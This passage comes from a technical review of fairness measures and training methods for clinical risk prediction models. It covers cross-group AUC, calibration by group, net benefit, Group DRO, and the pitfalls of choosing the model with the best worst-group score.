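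Because five groups have 20 cross-group AUCs, Kallus and Zhou also compare one group's cases with all non-cases, and one group's non-cases with all cases. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, exclude pairs in which both patients belong to the group, so that good ranking within it cannot mask poor ranking against other groups. For the cases in group 2 of the example, Kallus and Zhou's measure gives 0.5 and Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah's gives 0. A low AUC for a group's cases means staff may overlook its sick patients, and a low AUC for its non-cases means they may treat its healthy patients needlessly.

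Unequal cross-group AUCs do not prove that a model is wrong, because exact risks can produce them too. In the previous section's example of younger and older patients, half of the younger ones and 80% of the older ones had a risk of 40%, and the rest had a risk of 5%. A model that gives everyone exactly the right risk has these AUCs:

| | Younger non-cases | Older non-cases |
|---|---|---|
| Younger cases | 0.75 | 0.59 |
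| Older cases | 0.79 | 0.63 |

The two cross-group AUCs differ by 0.20 only because the disease is more common among older patients. Part of the difference between men and women in the Framingham data may have the same cause. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when base rates differ, calling such a difference unfair assumes that patients in different groups should face similar risks of misranking.

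Kallus and Zhou also show that the disparity is easy to remove. They applied an order-preserving transformation to one group's scores, which brought the Framingham figures to 0.761 and 0.758 and left the overall AUC almost unchanged (0.772 against 0.771). Such a transformation cannot change either group's own AUC. But the adjusted scores may no longer be accurate risks, and Kallus and Zhou doubt that adjustment is the right response.

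Cross-group AUC seems better used as a diagnostic. An auditor can calculate the cross-group AUCs expected if the predicted risks were exact, by counting each patient as a case with probability equal to their predicted risk. If the measured values differ clearly from these, the model probably overestimates risk in one group relative to the other.

The two kinds of misranking may also matter to different degrees. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026), which extends the measure to outcomes that develop over time, gives the example of a model that guides colonoscopy. Correctly ranking a patient from group a ahead of one from group b helps the first get treated and spares the second an unnecessary procedure. The paper proposes weighting the cross-group figures by how much each group gains, which is sensible where those gains can be estimated.

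### One figure per group

Wang and colleagues wanted something simpler than a table of every pair of groups. Their measure, the group-level AUC or gAUC, uses every pair in which at least one patient belongs to the group:

gAUC(m) = correctly ordered pairs involving group m / all pairs involving group m

For k groups, this gives k values instead of k². Each is a weighted average of the group's own AUC and all cross-group AUCs that involve it. Wang and colleagues defined a parallel measure, the gCI, for the C statistic, which is the version of AUC that accounts for when each event happened.

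They tested both on PREVENT, the cardiovascular risk equation, with records from Truveta, an American health data company. In the test set, 2,934 people had a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The average follow-up was 7.1 years.

| Group | Group AUC | gAUC | Group C statistic | gCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
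| Hispanic | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

Unlike the ordinary AUC, the gAUC is 0.08 lower for Asian patients than for Black and White patients. Wang and colleagues conclude that the new measures detect disparities that comparisons within groups miss.

The table also shows that the equation performs worst for Asian and Hispanic patients and best for people with public insurance by gAUC, but best for Asian and Hispanic patients and worst for people with public insurance by gCI. Wang and colleagues call the two patterns "related but not identical", which understates the difference. The measures count different pairs, because the C statistic leaves out a pair if the non-case's follow-up ended before the case's event, but follow-up would have to differ enormously between groups to turn the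 best result into the worst. Until someone explains the reversal, neither column is a safe basis for saying which group PREVENT serves badly.

Part of the reason is probably that gAUC mixes the two directions of cross-group ranking. If people with public insurance tend to have high scores, their cases will usually outrank other people's non-cases, but other people's cases will less often outrank publicly insured non-cases. The average depends on which kind of pair is more common. In the eight-patient example, gAUC is 8/12, or 0.67, for both groups, so it signals a problem without showing that group 2's cases are the ones going unflagged. Wang and colleagues regard this symmetry as part of the measure's simplicity, but it discards the most useful information in the cross-group AUCs.

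For a small group, gAUC also depends very little on ranking inside the group. If a group has 5% of the cases and 5% of the non-cases, only 2.6% of the pairs that involve it are between two of its own members. If its own AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.50 and its cross-group AUCs did not change, its gAUC would fall by less than 0.01. So gAUC cannot replace the group AUC. Wang and colleagues say that gAUC should not be used alone and that it is highly uncertain for small groups.

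An auditor with two or three groups can report the full table of cross-group AUCs. With more groups, the auditor can report the one-against-the-rest versions, which take two numbers per group instead of one, but the extra number is worth including.

### Calibration within each group

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can be badly wrong about the level of risk in one group without affecting that group's AUC. Suppose a model predicted risks of 1% and 15% for group P from the previous section, instead of 2% and 30%. The AUC would still be 0.76, but a hospital that treats patients with a predicted risk above 20% would treat none of the group's 160 future cases instead of 150.

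The simplest check is to compare the number of cases in each group with the number the model predicted. Here the model would predict 80 cases, but 160 would occur. This check can miss errors that cancel out. The earlier model that gave the patients in group Q risks of 2% and 30% instead of 10% and 22% would predict the right total, even though every individual risk was off by eight percentage points.

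For this reason, *KAISEN* sorts each group's patients into bins by predicted risk and averages the differences:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of the group's patients in the bin) × |observed frequency − average predicted risk|

For group Q this gives 0.08. The choice of bins can affect the result, so *KAISEN* calculates the error with both equal-width and equal-size bins. It also reports the largest error, since an average can hide one badly miscalibrated range of risks.

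Chance makes small groups look miscalibrated, just as it widens the AUC gap. Suppose a group has 100 patients, each with a true and predicted risk of about 16%, sorted into ten bins of ten. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its measured calibration error would average about 0.10 because the observed frequency varies so much among ten patients. For a group this size, an auditor should compare only the total numbers of predicted and observed events, with a confidence interval.

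Pfohl and colleagues (2020) distinguish a group's absolute calibration error from its relative error, which compares the group's observed risks with those of all patients who had the same score. If the relative error is small, one correction for all patients may be enough. A large relative error means that the same score corresponds to different risks in different groups, so a single threshold treats those groups differently.

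Pfohl and colleagues report on a model that predicted readmission within 30 days at Stanford. Its AUC was 0.66 for Black patients, 0.71 for White patients and 0.78 for Asian patients, but on average it overestimated risk by less than one percentage point in every group. They describe these errors as small, and they are in absolute terms, but only about 6% of Black patients were readmitted, so an error of 0.7 points is about an eighth of their risk. An auditor who looked only at calibration would miss how poorly the model separated high-risk from low-risk Black patients.

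### Errors at the threshold

Groups with equal AUCs can have unequal error rates at the threshold in use. If a model's scores are higher in one group for both cases and non-cases, that group gets more false alarms and the other gets more missed diagnoses.

Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how common this is. They built 117 models, one for each pairing of nine publicly available image encoders (networks that turn an image into a list of numbers) with 13 chest X-ray findings. Each model used a single threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive images in the data held back for tuning.

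| Hospital | Models with a significant race difference in AUC | Models with a significant race difference in false positive rate | Median difference in false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| Stanford | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

Among patients under 40 in Boston, the models typically raised a false alarm on 13 of 100 X-rays from Hispanic patients, compared with 28 of 100 from White patients. This lower false positive rate did not mean better care for Hispanic patients, because the models also detected only 50 of 100 findings in them, compared with 70 of 100 in White patients. Training the encoders on racially balanced data made no visible difference to the gap in false positives.

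This is strong evidence that similar AUCs can accompany different error rates, but weaker evidence that the AUCs were equal. In Boston, the typical AUC difference between races was 0.060, but a difference had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of tests. Differences in sensitivity between races were not significant at either hospital. AUC also differed between some groups. Lotfinia and colleagues compared age bands within hospitals and found significant AUC differences in 64 of the 117 models.

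Pooling the two hospitals' data made the race difference in AUC significant in 40 models, although it had not been significant in any model at either hospital alone. The hospitals had different proportions of each race, so a difference between hospitals could look like one between races. An auditor with data from several hospitals should therefore report results for each hospital separately before combining them.

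Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, argue that audits should measure over-diagnosis and under-diagnosis directly. They score the disparity between groups as:

disparity = 1 − ½ × (lowest sensitivity / highest sensitivity + lowest false positive rate / highest false positive rate)

A disparity of zero means that all groups have equal error rates. In the eight-patient example, the disparity at a threshold of 0.55 is 1, the worst possible value, even though both groups have perfect AUCs.

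They also trained models to reduce this disparity. In each batch of training images, their method finds the group whose cases have the lowest average score and the group whose non-cases have the highest. It then penalizes the model when low-scoring cases in the first group rank below non-cases from any group, or when high-scoring non-cases in the second group rank above cases from any group. The method compares all age, race and sex groups together, so its target can change from an age band to a racial group during training.

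| Data | Disparity, ordinary training | Disparity, new method | Overall AUC, ordinary training | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,300 retinal scans (glaucoma) | 0.354 | 0.226 | 0.845 | −0.006 |
| 82,282 chest X-rays (three findings) | 0.254 | 0.127 | 0.749 | −0.007 |

The disparity fell by more than with any of five existing methods, and AUC fell only very slightly. Kurian and colleagues report the overall AUC and ratios between groups, but not each group's error rates, so readers cannot check for levelling down. By these ratios, false positive rates of 1% and 2% are also as unequal as 20% and 40%. Every chest X-ray came from a patient with at least one of the three findings, so the false positive rates may not apply to ordinary patients.

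### Why equal error rates can be the wrong target

A hospital can treat every patient correctly according to their individual risk and still have unequal error rates, as groups P and Q showed.

Net benefit is a way to judge the decisions themselves. It counts the cases a hospital treats and subtracts the non-cases it treats, weighted by how much harm unnecessary treatment does:

net benefit = (true positives − false positives × t / (1 − t)) / number of patients

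Here t is the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors and patients think treatment is worthwhile at a 20% risk but not below, they accept four unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as a quarter of a true positive.

When each patient's risk was known exactly, treating everyone with a risk above 20% reached 94% of future cases in group P and 69% in group Q. The hospital might try to make these percentages equal.

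| Policy | Sensitivity in P | Net benefit in P, per 1,000 | Sensitivity in Q | Net benefit in Q, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat above 20% in both groups | 94% | 62.5 | 69% | 12.5 |
| Treat more patients in Q | 94% | 62.5 | 94% | −37.5 |
| Treat fewer patients in P | 69% | 45.8 | 69% | 12.5 |

To raise sensitivity in Q, the hospital has to treat 400 patients whose risk is only 10%. The harm from the extra false positives outweighs the benefit of treating the extra cases by so much that group Q would be better off if the hospital treated none of its members. Treating fewer patients in P to equalise sensitivity would be levelling down, because it would make P worse off without helping Q. The best available policy for both groups therefore has unequal sensitivity, although Q benefits much less from the model and would gain from better predictors.

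This argument holds only if 20% is the right threshold for everyone and the predicted risks are accurate. If a group has worse error rates because the model underestimates its risk, the hospital should correct the predictions, and comparing error rates can help reveal the problem.

### The statin study

In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested the argument on the decision to prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol. American guidelines recommend considering statins according to a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. Pfohl and colleagues used two thresholds from these guidelines, 7.5% and 20%.

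They trained models on insurance records covering 5.8 million people aged 40 to 75 who had no history of cardiovascular disease and had never taken statins. The estimated ten-year risk was 8.3% for Asian patients, 10.4% for Hispanic patients, 11.0% for White patients and 13.6% for Black patients. From trials, they estimated that a moderate dose of statins would lower each person's risk by 27.5%. With that assumption, their version of net benefit simplifies to:

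net benefit = 0.275 × share of patients treated × (event rate among those patients without statins − threshold)

For example, if doctors treated 60% of a group at the 7.5% threshold, and 15% of those patients would otherwise have had an event, the net benefit would be 0.275 × 0.60 × (0.15 − 0.075), or about 12 events prevented per 1,000 people after subtracting the harms of treatment.

With ordinary training, sensitivity and false positive rates were higher in groups at higher risk, as one would expect from a model that fits every group well. Both were highest for Black patients and lowest for Asian patients. Pfohl and colleagues then added a penalty for unequal error rates and gradually increased it. The error rates converged, but AUC fell in every group. At the largest penalties, predicted risks clustered near the average, so the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones.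 Net benefit fell in every racial and ethnic group.

Most of that loss came from miscalibration rather than worse ranking. Doctors could recover much of it by moving the threshold to the score at which the observed risk was 7.5% or 20%. But once Pfohl and colleagues adjusted the thresholds, the error rates were again about as unequal as under ordinary training, or more so. The penalty had equalized the error rates largely by making doctors act at the wrong level of risk.

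They also tried training a separate model for each group, and training models to reduce differences in AUC between groups or to raise the worst group's AUC. Some of these models gave a group slightly more net benefit at the standard thresholds, but only because they were better calibrated at those thresholds. After the thresholds were adjusted, no method did better for any group than ordinary training on all patients.

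The study is good evidence against using equal error rates as a target for statins, and also shows that ordinary training does not guarantee good calibration. A large weakness in its data is that about 82% of patients left the records, started statins or died of something else before their ten-year outcome was known. Pfohl and colleagues gave extra weight to similar patients with known outcomes, which works only if the records explain why people dropped out. They also assumed that doctors recorded heart attacks and strokes equally well in every group and that anyone who should have a statin can get one. If a hospital has too few places for everyone above the threshold, they expect some groups to lose more than others, even with a well-calibrated model.

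### Comparing benefit between groups

Ordinary net benefit works well for choosing between models within a group but can mislead when comparing groups. If a hospital treats nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, although the policy does most harm where the disease is most common. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct for this by starting from the share of the group that stays free of the disease without treatment:

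subgroup net benefit = 1 − share who are cases + λ × net benefit

Here λ is the effectiveness of the treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). A group with a value of 1 has no burden from the disease.

They applied this to a model for referring people to a diabetes prevention programme, using the records of 477,558 people in the UK Biobank research database. They set the threshold at 15% and λ at 0.58.

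| Subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred | 9,801 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
| Referral by the model | 9,808 | 9,597 | 9,435 |

The model helped all three groups and narrowed the difference between White and Asian people from 421 to 373. A version that did not use ethnicity underestimated risk in Asian people and gave them 32 fewer units of benefit per 10,000, more than half their gain from the first model. Levelling down is still possible with this measure. Referring a random 5% of people narrowed the gap by 25 but made both groups worse off, so an auditor should check that the benefit rises in the worst-off group.

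Adding up net benefit across groups also assumes that a unit of net benefit is worth the same in every group. *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness* (2026) points out that a threshold reflects only the ratio of harm to benefit, so two groups can share a threshold even if treatment matters much more to one of them. Suppose model A has a net benefit of 30 per 1,000 in one group and 10 in another of the same size, and model B has 10 and 40. B has the higher total, 50 to 40. But if the benefits and harms of treatment are both only 40% as large in the second group, that group's net benefit counts 40% as much, and A is better by 34 to 26.

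When treatment is scarce, the hospital also has to choose whose benefit to put first. In a second example, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used a lung cancer model to decide whom to invite for a scan, with enough capacity for only 3% of people. They found that a lower threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population raised that group's benefit by up to 4.2 units per 10,000 and lowered the overall benefit by at most 0.8. They call the overall difference very small, but it already includes the deprived group's gain. If the fifths are equal in size, everyone else loses about 2 units per 10,000 on average. Whether that is fair depends on how much priority the most deprived should have, but the calculation does put the gain and the loss in the same units.

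## Training and selecting models for the worst group

While building a model, developers can train it to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst, or train many models in the ordinary way and keep the one with the highest minimum AUC. Both approaches have helped on some data, but on medical data ordinary training on all patients has usually done about as well.

### Minimax training step by step

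Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all patients. A patient's loss measures how far the predicted risk was from the actual outcome. The usual version, cross-entropy, is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to that outcome. For a patient who dies, the loss is 0.22 if the model predicted an 80% risk of death and 1.61 if it predicted 20%. A group with 2% of the patients has only 2% of the weight in the average, so a model can fit that group badly and still have a low average loss.

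Minimax training instead minimizes the loss of whichever group has the highest:

choose the model with the lowest value of max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₖ)

Here Lᵢ is the average loss in group i. The standard method is Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization. As *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains, it prepares a model for the worst mix of groups that the model could meet in use. That mix always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, describe an algorithm that works towards this goal in small steps:

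1. Give each group a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Draw a batch of patients and calculate each group's average loss.
3. Multiply each group's weight by exp(η × its loss), then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model slightly to lower the weighted sum of the group losses.
5. Repeat with a new batch.

The number η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.50, and η is 1. After one round the weights are 0.29, 0.31 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same, the third group's weight would reach 0.88 after ten rounds. Normally the third group's loss falls as the model fits it better, until another group has the highest loss and its weight starts to rise.

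This can go wrong when the worst group is very small. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports that on small data sets the weights can collapse onto a single hard group. One of its groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had five training scans, and a network that concentrates on so few scans can memorize them. The study adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality. *Mitigating Disparities in Prostate Cancer Survival Prediction Through Fairness‐Aware Machine Learning Models* instead counts the whole cohort as one more group, so that training focuses on overall results if they become worse than those of any other group.

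### The highest loss and the lowest AUC

The group with the highest loss may not be the one with the lowest AUC. Pfohl and colleagues trained an ordinary model to predict at admission which of 212,140 Stanford patients would die in hospital. The last column below gives the loss of a hypothetical model that assigns every patient the average risk for their age band, so its AUC is 0.5 in each band.

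| Age | Patients | Died | AUC of the ordinary model (95% interval) | Loss from average risk alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 24,638 | 0.7% | 0.73 (0.64 to 0.80) | 0.041 |
| 30–44 | 47,177 | 0.6% | 0.89 (0.86 to 0.92) | 0.037 |
| 45–54 | 28,847 | 1.8% | 0.82 (0.78 to 0.85) | 0.090 |
| 55–64 | 37,717 | 2.5% | 0.82 (0.80 to 0.84) | 0.117 |
| 65–74 | 38,555 | 2.9% | 0.79 (0.76 to 0.81) | 0.132 |
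| 75–89 | 35,206 | 4.1% | 0.73 (0.70 to 0.75) | 0.170 |

The imaginary model ranks patients equally badly at every age, but its loss is four times as high in the oldest band as in the youngest, because more of the oldest patients die. Pfohl and colleagues found that the real model's losses also rose with mortality, with few exceptions. Minimax training on loss would therefore give most weight to the oldest patients and little to the youngest, whose AUC was just as low.

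A high loss can also be unavoidable. In the earlier example, the model predicted every patient's risk exactly, but its loss was still 0.35 in group P and 0.43 in group Q, where risks are harder to tell apart. Minimax training would shift nearly all the weight to Q, although no model with the same information could do better there. The loss in P could rise to 0.43 without worsening the objective.

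Pfohl and colleagues tried two corrections. One subtracts the loss that a group's mortality alone would produce (the last column of the table). The other updates each group's weight using its AUC, multiplying by exp(η × (1 − AUC)) in step 3, but still trains the model on the ordinary loss. They kept the ordinary loss because training a model directly for AUC rewards only correct ranking and is unlikely to produce calibrated risks.

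### Training on pairs of patients

Training directly for AUC is also technically difficult. Training makes small changes to a model to improve the objective, but a small change in a score usually leaves the order of the patients, and so the AUC, unchanged. Developers therefore replace the count of correctly ordered pairs with a smooth loss, such as log(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the case's score minus the non-case's. The loss is 0.47 if the case scores 0.5 higher than the non-case and 0.97 if it scores 0.5 lower.

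The other problem is that each pair needs a case and a non-case. In the Stanford data, a random batch of 512 patients would contain about 20 Black patients, and in two batches out of three none of them would have died, so the AUC for Black patients could not be computed. *Minimax AUC Fairness* (Yang, Ko and colleagues, 2022) solves this by sampling separately from the cases and non-cases of every group for each batch.

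With two groups, Yang and colleagues maximize whichever is lowest among the two group AUCs and the two cross-group AUCs. They tested this on data about income, bank marketing, reoffending and credit default, none of it medical. Compared with training for overall AUC alone, their method kept more than 99% of the overall AUC on the income and marketing data and slightly increased it on the other two datasets. On the income data, the differences between groups shrank much less when they left the cross-group AUCs out of the objective.

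Their main results give the ratio of the lowest AUC to the highest, which can improve because the highest fell. They also prove that the algorithm converges, but the proof covers only the training data, not how well the result carries over to new people. In medicine, a model could also raise the lowest AUC without helping anyone. In the earlier example of younger and older patients, every predicted risk was exact, but the lowest of the four AUCs was 0.59, for younger cases against older non-cases. A model could raise it by scoring some younger patients higher than their risks justify.

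### Wrongly recorded groups

All of these methods rely on knowing each patient's group. *Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for data in which some of the recorded groups are wrong. The method estimates how many group labels are wrong, considers every population consistent with the records and that error rate, and requires fairness in the worst of them.

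Wu and colleagues require that no group AUC or cross-group AUC exceed the overall AUC. Since the overall AUC is a weighted average of the others, this is possible only if they are all equal. A model that ranks everyone at random would meet this condition, with every AUC at 0.5, so they also maximize the overall AUC. A pure max-min rule avoids this problem because it prefers any model whose lowest AUC is above 0.5. But once the worst group's AUC can't be improved further, the rule does nothing to keep the other groups' AUCs high, so it makes sense to add the overall AUC to that objective too.

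The researchers tested the method by changing the recorded group of some people in the training data. The table shows results for the income data, grouped by sex. "Largest difference" is the largest gap between the overall AUC and any group or cross-group AUC.

| Training | Overall AUC, 10% of labels wrong | Largest difference | Overall AUC, 50% of labels wrong | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
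| For overall AUC only | 0.916 | 0.079 | 0.913 | 0.077 |
| Yang and colleagues | 0.906 | 0.035 | 0.901 | 0.038 |
| Wu and colleagues | 0.906 | 0.033 | 0.898 | 0.032 |

With only two groups and half the labels wrong, a person's actual sex can't be inferred from their recorded sex. Yet the method of Yang and colleagues did almost as well as with 10% wrong, so its benefit on these data may depend little on knowing the groups. The evidence is mixed, however, because Wu and colleagues found in a separate experiment that this method became clearly less fair as errors increased. The new method had a larger advantage on the bank data. With 10% of labels wrong, the largest difference was 0.088, compared with 0.125 for the older method and 0.157 without any fairness aim. The overall AUCs were 0.904, 0.915 and 0.929 respectively, so overall performance fell as the groups became more equal.

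### Adversarial reweighting

In 2020, Lahoti and colleagues tried to help the worst-off group without group labels in training. They trained a learner, which predicts the outcome, against a second model called the adversary. The adversary uses each person's other characteristics and actual outcome to give more weight to the kinds of people for whom the learner's loss is high. As the learner improves on those people, the adversary moves the weight elsewhere. Everyone keeps a weight of at least 1, so nobody drops out of training.

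They compared this with ordinary training, an older robust method that focuses on the largest losses, and Min-Diff, which penalizes differences in false positive rate between the sexes and between races. The figures are averages over ten runs.

| Data | Training | Overall AUC | Minimum | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Ordinary | 0.898 | 0.867 | 0.875 |
| | Older robust method | 0.899 | 0.869 | 0.933 |
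| | Adversarial reweighting | 0.907 | 0.881 | 0.942 |
| | Min-Diff | 0.847 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Law students | Ordinary | 0.813 | 0.790 | 0.824 |
| | Older robust method | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.729 |
| | Adversarial reweighting | 0.823 | 0.798 | 0.832 |
| | Min-Diff | 0.826 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Ordinary | 0.748 | 0.674 | 0.774 |
| | Older robust method | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.704 |
| | Adversarial reweighting | 0.743 | 0.658 | 0.785 |
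| | Min-Diff | 0.730 | 0.645 | 0.748 |

Adversarial reweighting improved both fairness and overall performance on the income and law school data, although researchers had generally expected fairness to reduce overall performance. On COMPAS, the minimum AUC fell by 0.016 while the smallest group's AUC rose by 0.011, so an auditor's conclusion would depend on which of the two they reported.

The minimum also does not show clearly which groups gained on the income data. The AUC for Black women rose from 0.875 to 0.942. White men, whose AUC rose only from 0.879 to 0.881, then had the lowest. In the table, these changes appear as a rise of 0.014 in the minimum.

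Lahoti and colleagues conclude that reducing gaps between groups does not necessarily help the worst-off. This holds on two of the data sets, where Min-Diff had a lower minimum AUC than ordinary training, but on the law school data Min-Diff had the best results of any method. On the income data, weighting people by the rarity of their group and outcome gave a minimum AUC of 0.877, close to that of adversarial reweighting. This weighting is much simpler, but it requires group labels, which adversarial reweighting does not need.

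Lahoti and colleagues suspect that errors in the recorded outcomes caused the poor results on COMPAS. A method that gives more weight to badly predicted people cannot distinguish a neglected group from people whose outcomes were recorded wrongly. When they deliberately changed outcomes in the income data, the older robust method's performance fell sharply once more than 20% were wrong, and adversarial reweighting also performed worse. The same problem can arise in hospitals when the diagnoses in their records are wrong.

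### The comparison on health records

The study by Pfohl and colleagues is the most relevant test for hospitals. They predicted death, long stays and readmission within 30 days for the Stanford patients. They also used the first 48 hours of intensive care records to predict death for 21,139 patients in MIMIC-III and 30,680 in eICU, a database from hospitals across the United States. They grouped patients separately by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity.

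For each task, they compared ordinary training on all patients with four alternatives:

- a separate model for each group
- batches with equal numbers of patients from every group
- ordinary training, but with the worst group's loss or AUC deciding when to stop and which settings to keep
- five versions of Group DRO, including the two corrections described above

No alternative consistently beat ordinary training overall, for the worst group or within each group. For predicting deaths at Stanford, choosing settings by worst-group AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007, but it did not detectably raise the worst-group AUC and it made calibration worse. Balancing the groups in each training batch improved calibration for Black patients, and training separate models improved it for the two youngest age bands. Group DRO by age mostly made results worse, especially for younger patients, and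 the version that used AUC to update the group weights did the most harm. A likely reason is that the youngest band had only about 85 deaths in each training run, so a model that concentrated on them would overfit.

The alternatives may still help in some cases. The 95% interval for the youngest band's AUC runs from 0.64 to 0.80, so the study could easily have missed an improvement of a few hundredths. Pfohl and colleagues also note that they used flexible models and large data sets, and that the alternatives might do more for simpler models or smaller data sets. This is plausible because, if blood pressure matters more in one group, an equation with a single coefficient for it has to compromise between the groups, and the weights determine which group the equation fits better. A flexible network can often fit both groups at once, so changing the weights has little effect.

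### The benchmarks on medical images

In their MEDFAIR benchmark, Zong and colleagues trained more than 7,000 models on ten medical image datasets. The datasets ranged from 110 to 370,955 images and covered chest X-rays, eye photographs and scans, skin photographs, heart and lung CT scans, and brain scans. They compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including Group DRO, giving smaller groups more weight, and training a network to remove information about a patient's sex or race from its internal features.

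They ranked the methods on each set of images and tested whether the average ranks differed. No method was significantly better than ordinary training in worst-group AUC, AUC gap or overall AUC. The same was true when they tested models on images from another source, where some methods that had ranked above ordinary training ranked below it. A method called SWAD, which averages a network's parameters over many training steps, ranked first for both worst-group and overall AUC. SWAD is not designed to improve fairness, and its lead was not statistically significant.

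Later results mostly agree. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), a broader comparison of image models, found that well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat many specialized methods and that no method was best on every data set. Randomly altering the training images, a standard technique not designed for fairness, improved both fairness and accuracy on several data sets. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) tried to remove signs of age and sex from X-rays. The original model's typical worst-group AUC over 15 findings was 0.731 by age and 0.760 by sex. The best alternative only matched it, and one version was clearly worse.

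*OxEnsemble* (2025) is one exception. It combines several models that each aim at both fairness and accuracy, and it beat ordinary training and every other method it was compared with on two sets of skin images. However, the score used in that comparison combines fairness and accuracy, so it does not show how much the worst group's AUC rose. The loss in overall AUC also varies widely between methods. The method of Kurian and colleagues barely lowered the overall AUC, but a competing method in the same study lowered it by 0.061.

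### Why selecting by the minimum rewards luck

Developers usually train many models with different settings and choose one using validation data held back from training. Research on ordinary photographs strongly supports choosing the model with the best worst-group accuracy. *Change is Hard* (2023) cites a drop of more than 20% in worst-group accuracy when researchers chose by average accuracy instead. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) found that training on equal numbers from each group came within 1.7 points of Group DRO, but that every method did worse when researchers ignored the groups in choosing a model. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), choosing by worst-group accuracy still worked with a twentieth of the validation data.

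The medical evidence is less consistent. Choosing models by their worst-group performance helped in MEDFAIR, where it had an average rank of about 1.5 among three selection rules for worst-group AUC, compared with 2.5 for choosing by overall performance. It did not help the worst group in the Stanford data. The likely explanation is that the differences between medical models can be small relative to the noise. In the photographs, a model could fail in one group by relying on a misleading background, and that failure is obvious even in a small sample. Two hospital models may differ in AUC by 0.01 in a group where the standard error is several times as large. For Stanford patients under 30, the validation data included only about 21 deaths, which gives a standard error of about 0.06.

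Suppose a hospital has 20 models, all with a true AUC of 0.80 in the smallest group. One of them has a true AUC of 0.90 in every other group, and the other 19 have 0.87. The models share much of their error because they are tested on the same patients, so assume that chance moves each model's measured AUC in the smallest group by only 0.02 relative to the other models. Assume also that the AUCs in the larger groups are measured exactly.

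Every model's minimum comes from the smallest group, so the hospital will pick the model that scored highest there by chance. That model's measured minimum will be 0.837 on average, although its true minimum is 0.80. The hospital will find the model with an AUC of 0.90 only one time in 20. The other 19 times, it will pick a model whose AUC is 0.03 lower for most of its patients and no higher for the smallest group. Noise tends to make a single model's minimum too low, but choosing the highest of many minimums raises the reported figure.

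*ShakyPrepend* (2026) found the same problem in simulations designed so that the best model overall was not the best for the worst group. With 26,000 training points, choosing settings by worst-group loss improved results for the worst group. With 260, it could leave that group with a higher loss than if settings had been chosen by total loss. Every extra candidate adds another chance of a lucky result. *GeNeX* (2026) makes this point about checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, since keeping the best of 100 checkpoints means choosing among 100 models.

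### How to guard against a lucky choice

The most important safeguard is to measure the chosen model again on patients who played no part in training or selection. This gives an estimate of the model's performance that is not inflated by selection, though it does not improve the choice itself. If the developer then chooses a different model because the result was disappointing, those patients have become validation data and the developer needs a new test set.

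Developers can also reduce noise before selecting a model by rotating which patients serve as validation data and averaging each group's AUC over the rotations before taking the minimum. Pfohl and colleagues averaged five versions of each model before finding the worst group, but tested all five on the same validation patients. This reduces the effect of random variation in training, but not of which patients happened to be in the validation set. Groups with too few cases should not determine which model is selected.

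A third safeguard is to treat nearly equal minimums as ties. The developer resamples the validation patients, calculates on every resample how far each model's minimum AUC falls from that of the model with the highest minimum, and keeps the models whose minimums are not clearly lower. The developer then chooses the one with the highest size-weighted average. In the example, the standard error of the difference between two models' minimums is about 0.028. The model with 0.90 in the larger groups would usually be within two standard errors of the highest minimum, and would then be chosen for its average.

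Some selection rules depend less on a single group. *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) considers using the group at the 10th percentile instead of the worst group, which makes sense only with dozens of groups. Zong and colleagues also tested a rule that finds the highest AUC any model reached in each group and picks the model whose group AUCs are closest to those values. This rule uses every group's result, but chance tends to inflate the highest AUCs, so it needs the same precautions.

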